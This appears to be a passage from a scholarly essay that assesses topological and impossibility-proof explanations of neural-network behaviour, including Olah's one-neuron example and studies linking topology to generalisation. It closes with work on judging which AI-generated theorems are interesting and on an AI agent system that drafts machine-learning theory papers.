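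The clearest example comes from Christopher Olah. One class of points lies on a line from −1/3 to 1/3, and the other lies on both sides of it, from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. If each layer has only one neuron, with an activation function such as tanh, then each layer either keeps the points in order or reverses them. The inner class stays in the middle, so no single cut can isolate it, even with more training or more layers. With two neurons in a layer, one can switch on at −1/2 and the other at 1/2, and the inner class consists of the points that switch on only the first.

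This explanation is good because it covers every such failure, whereas a list of the weights in one failed network would explain only that case. But Rabiza's generalisation, that data in n dimensions need n + 1 neurons, is too broad, because one neuron is enough in any number of dimensions if the two classes lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary. The rule needs a condition such as one class surrounding the other. Even with enough neurons, training may fail to find the solution. Still, the argument shows that a non-causal explanation can be testable, because a single one-neuron network that separated the classes would refute it. Ren and Lim's theorem on linked rings has the same strength.

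Most of the studies Rabiza examines have no such proof. Rabiza accepts that many of them have found only correlations and calls them "candidate explanations". Ciprian Corneanu and others, for example, estimated test accuracy from persistent homology of the correlations between neurons, with errors of 4.6 to 8.45 per cent. Rabiza finds a real dependence plausible partly because other studies, including the one by Birdal and colleagues, also link topology to generalisation. But Tan and colleagues showed that the learning rate can produce much of that link, and studies that share a confounder do not confirm one another.

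Julian Stier and Michael Granitzer built 10,000 networks from random graphs and measured the distance from each node to the node farthest from it. Networks in which this distance varied more from node to node classified handwritten digits more accurately. Rabiza argues that the variation may explain the accuracy, because short paths help signals travel and long ones allow more processing. However, the graphs ranged from 97 to 4,365 edges, so their size is an obvious alternative explanation.

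Experiments that change the topology give better evidence. Some methods for graph networks delete edges from the input and check whether the prediction changes. This can show that the prediction depends on those edges, although it needs little mathematics beyond a list of connections. Rickard Gabrielsson and Gunnar Carlsson ran a more ambitious experiment, training networks on MNIST digits and testing them on photographs of house numbers. They fixed the first layer's filters to a circle of edge detectors in some networks, fixed them to random numbers in others, and let them train normally in the rest. The networks with the circle were substantially more accurate on the photographs.

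Rabiza notes that this experiment shows the effect of adding the circle, but not of removing one that a network has learned. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the circle from the effect of the edge detectors, because any set of edge detectors that covers all directions evenly forms a circle. Rabiza acknowledges that changing a topological property usually changes other properties too.

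Rabiza argues more broadly that networks with billions of interacting parameters are too complex to explain part by part, so people need abstract summaries that track fewer quantities. That is reasonable, but the weight norm and the learning rate are also simple summaries of a complex system. A topological summary has to explain something they leave out, so comparison with these baselines matters for explanation as well as prediction. Impossibility proofs meet this requirement most easily because they rule out every alternative setting of the weights.

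### When programs generate the theorems

Gangloff (2026) argues in *What makes a theorem interesting?* that AI programs now generate conjectures and lemmas faster than anyone can read them, so the main difficulty becomes deciding which to keep. Gangloff trained a simple statistical model on Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, to recognise the theorems that contributors had listed as main results. Given one listed and one unlisted theorem from the same subfield, the model ranked the listed one higher 78 per cent of the time. Contributors tended to list theorems with short statements and long proofs that draw on many areas. Counting how often later proofs used a theorem added almost no information.

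Gangloff points out that scientists have different priorities from mathematicians and value mathematics for what it lets them model, compute or predict. A program that chose theorems by mathematicians' preferences might therefore overlook the most useful results about networks. Dinh's counterexample on flat minima and the main idea behind μP, for example, are mathematically simple.

In *pAI/MSc*, Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026) describe a system of AI agents that drafts papers on machine-learning theory. They designed the system to resist mathiness, citing the literature on the problem. For example, when a draft makes a causal claim, the system requires experiments that intervene on the cause. The agents keep work on theory partly separate from work on experiments, because agents that shared too much information early on inherited one another's blind spots. The system can't certify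 that a result is correct or new, so people still have to judge both.

Abdelmoneum and colleagues also argue that no short-term score captures the long-run value of research, partly because its significance may take years to emerge, and that people can easily game any measure that becomes a target. This applies to the six questions too. Researchers told to beat a baseline could choose a weak one, as many did when they compared new optimisers with a badly tuned AdamW.
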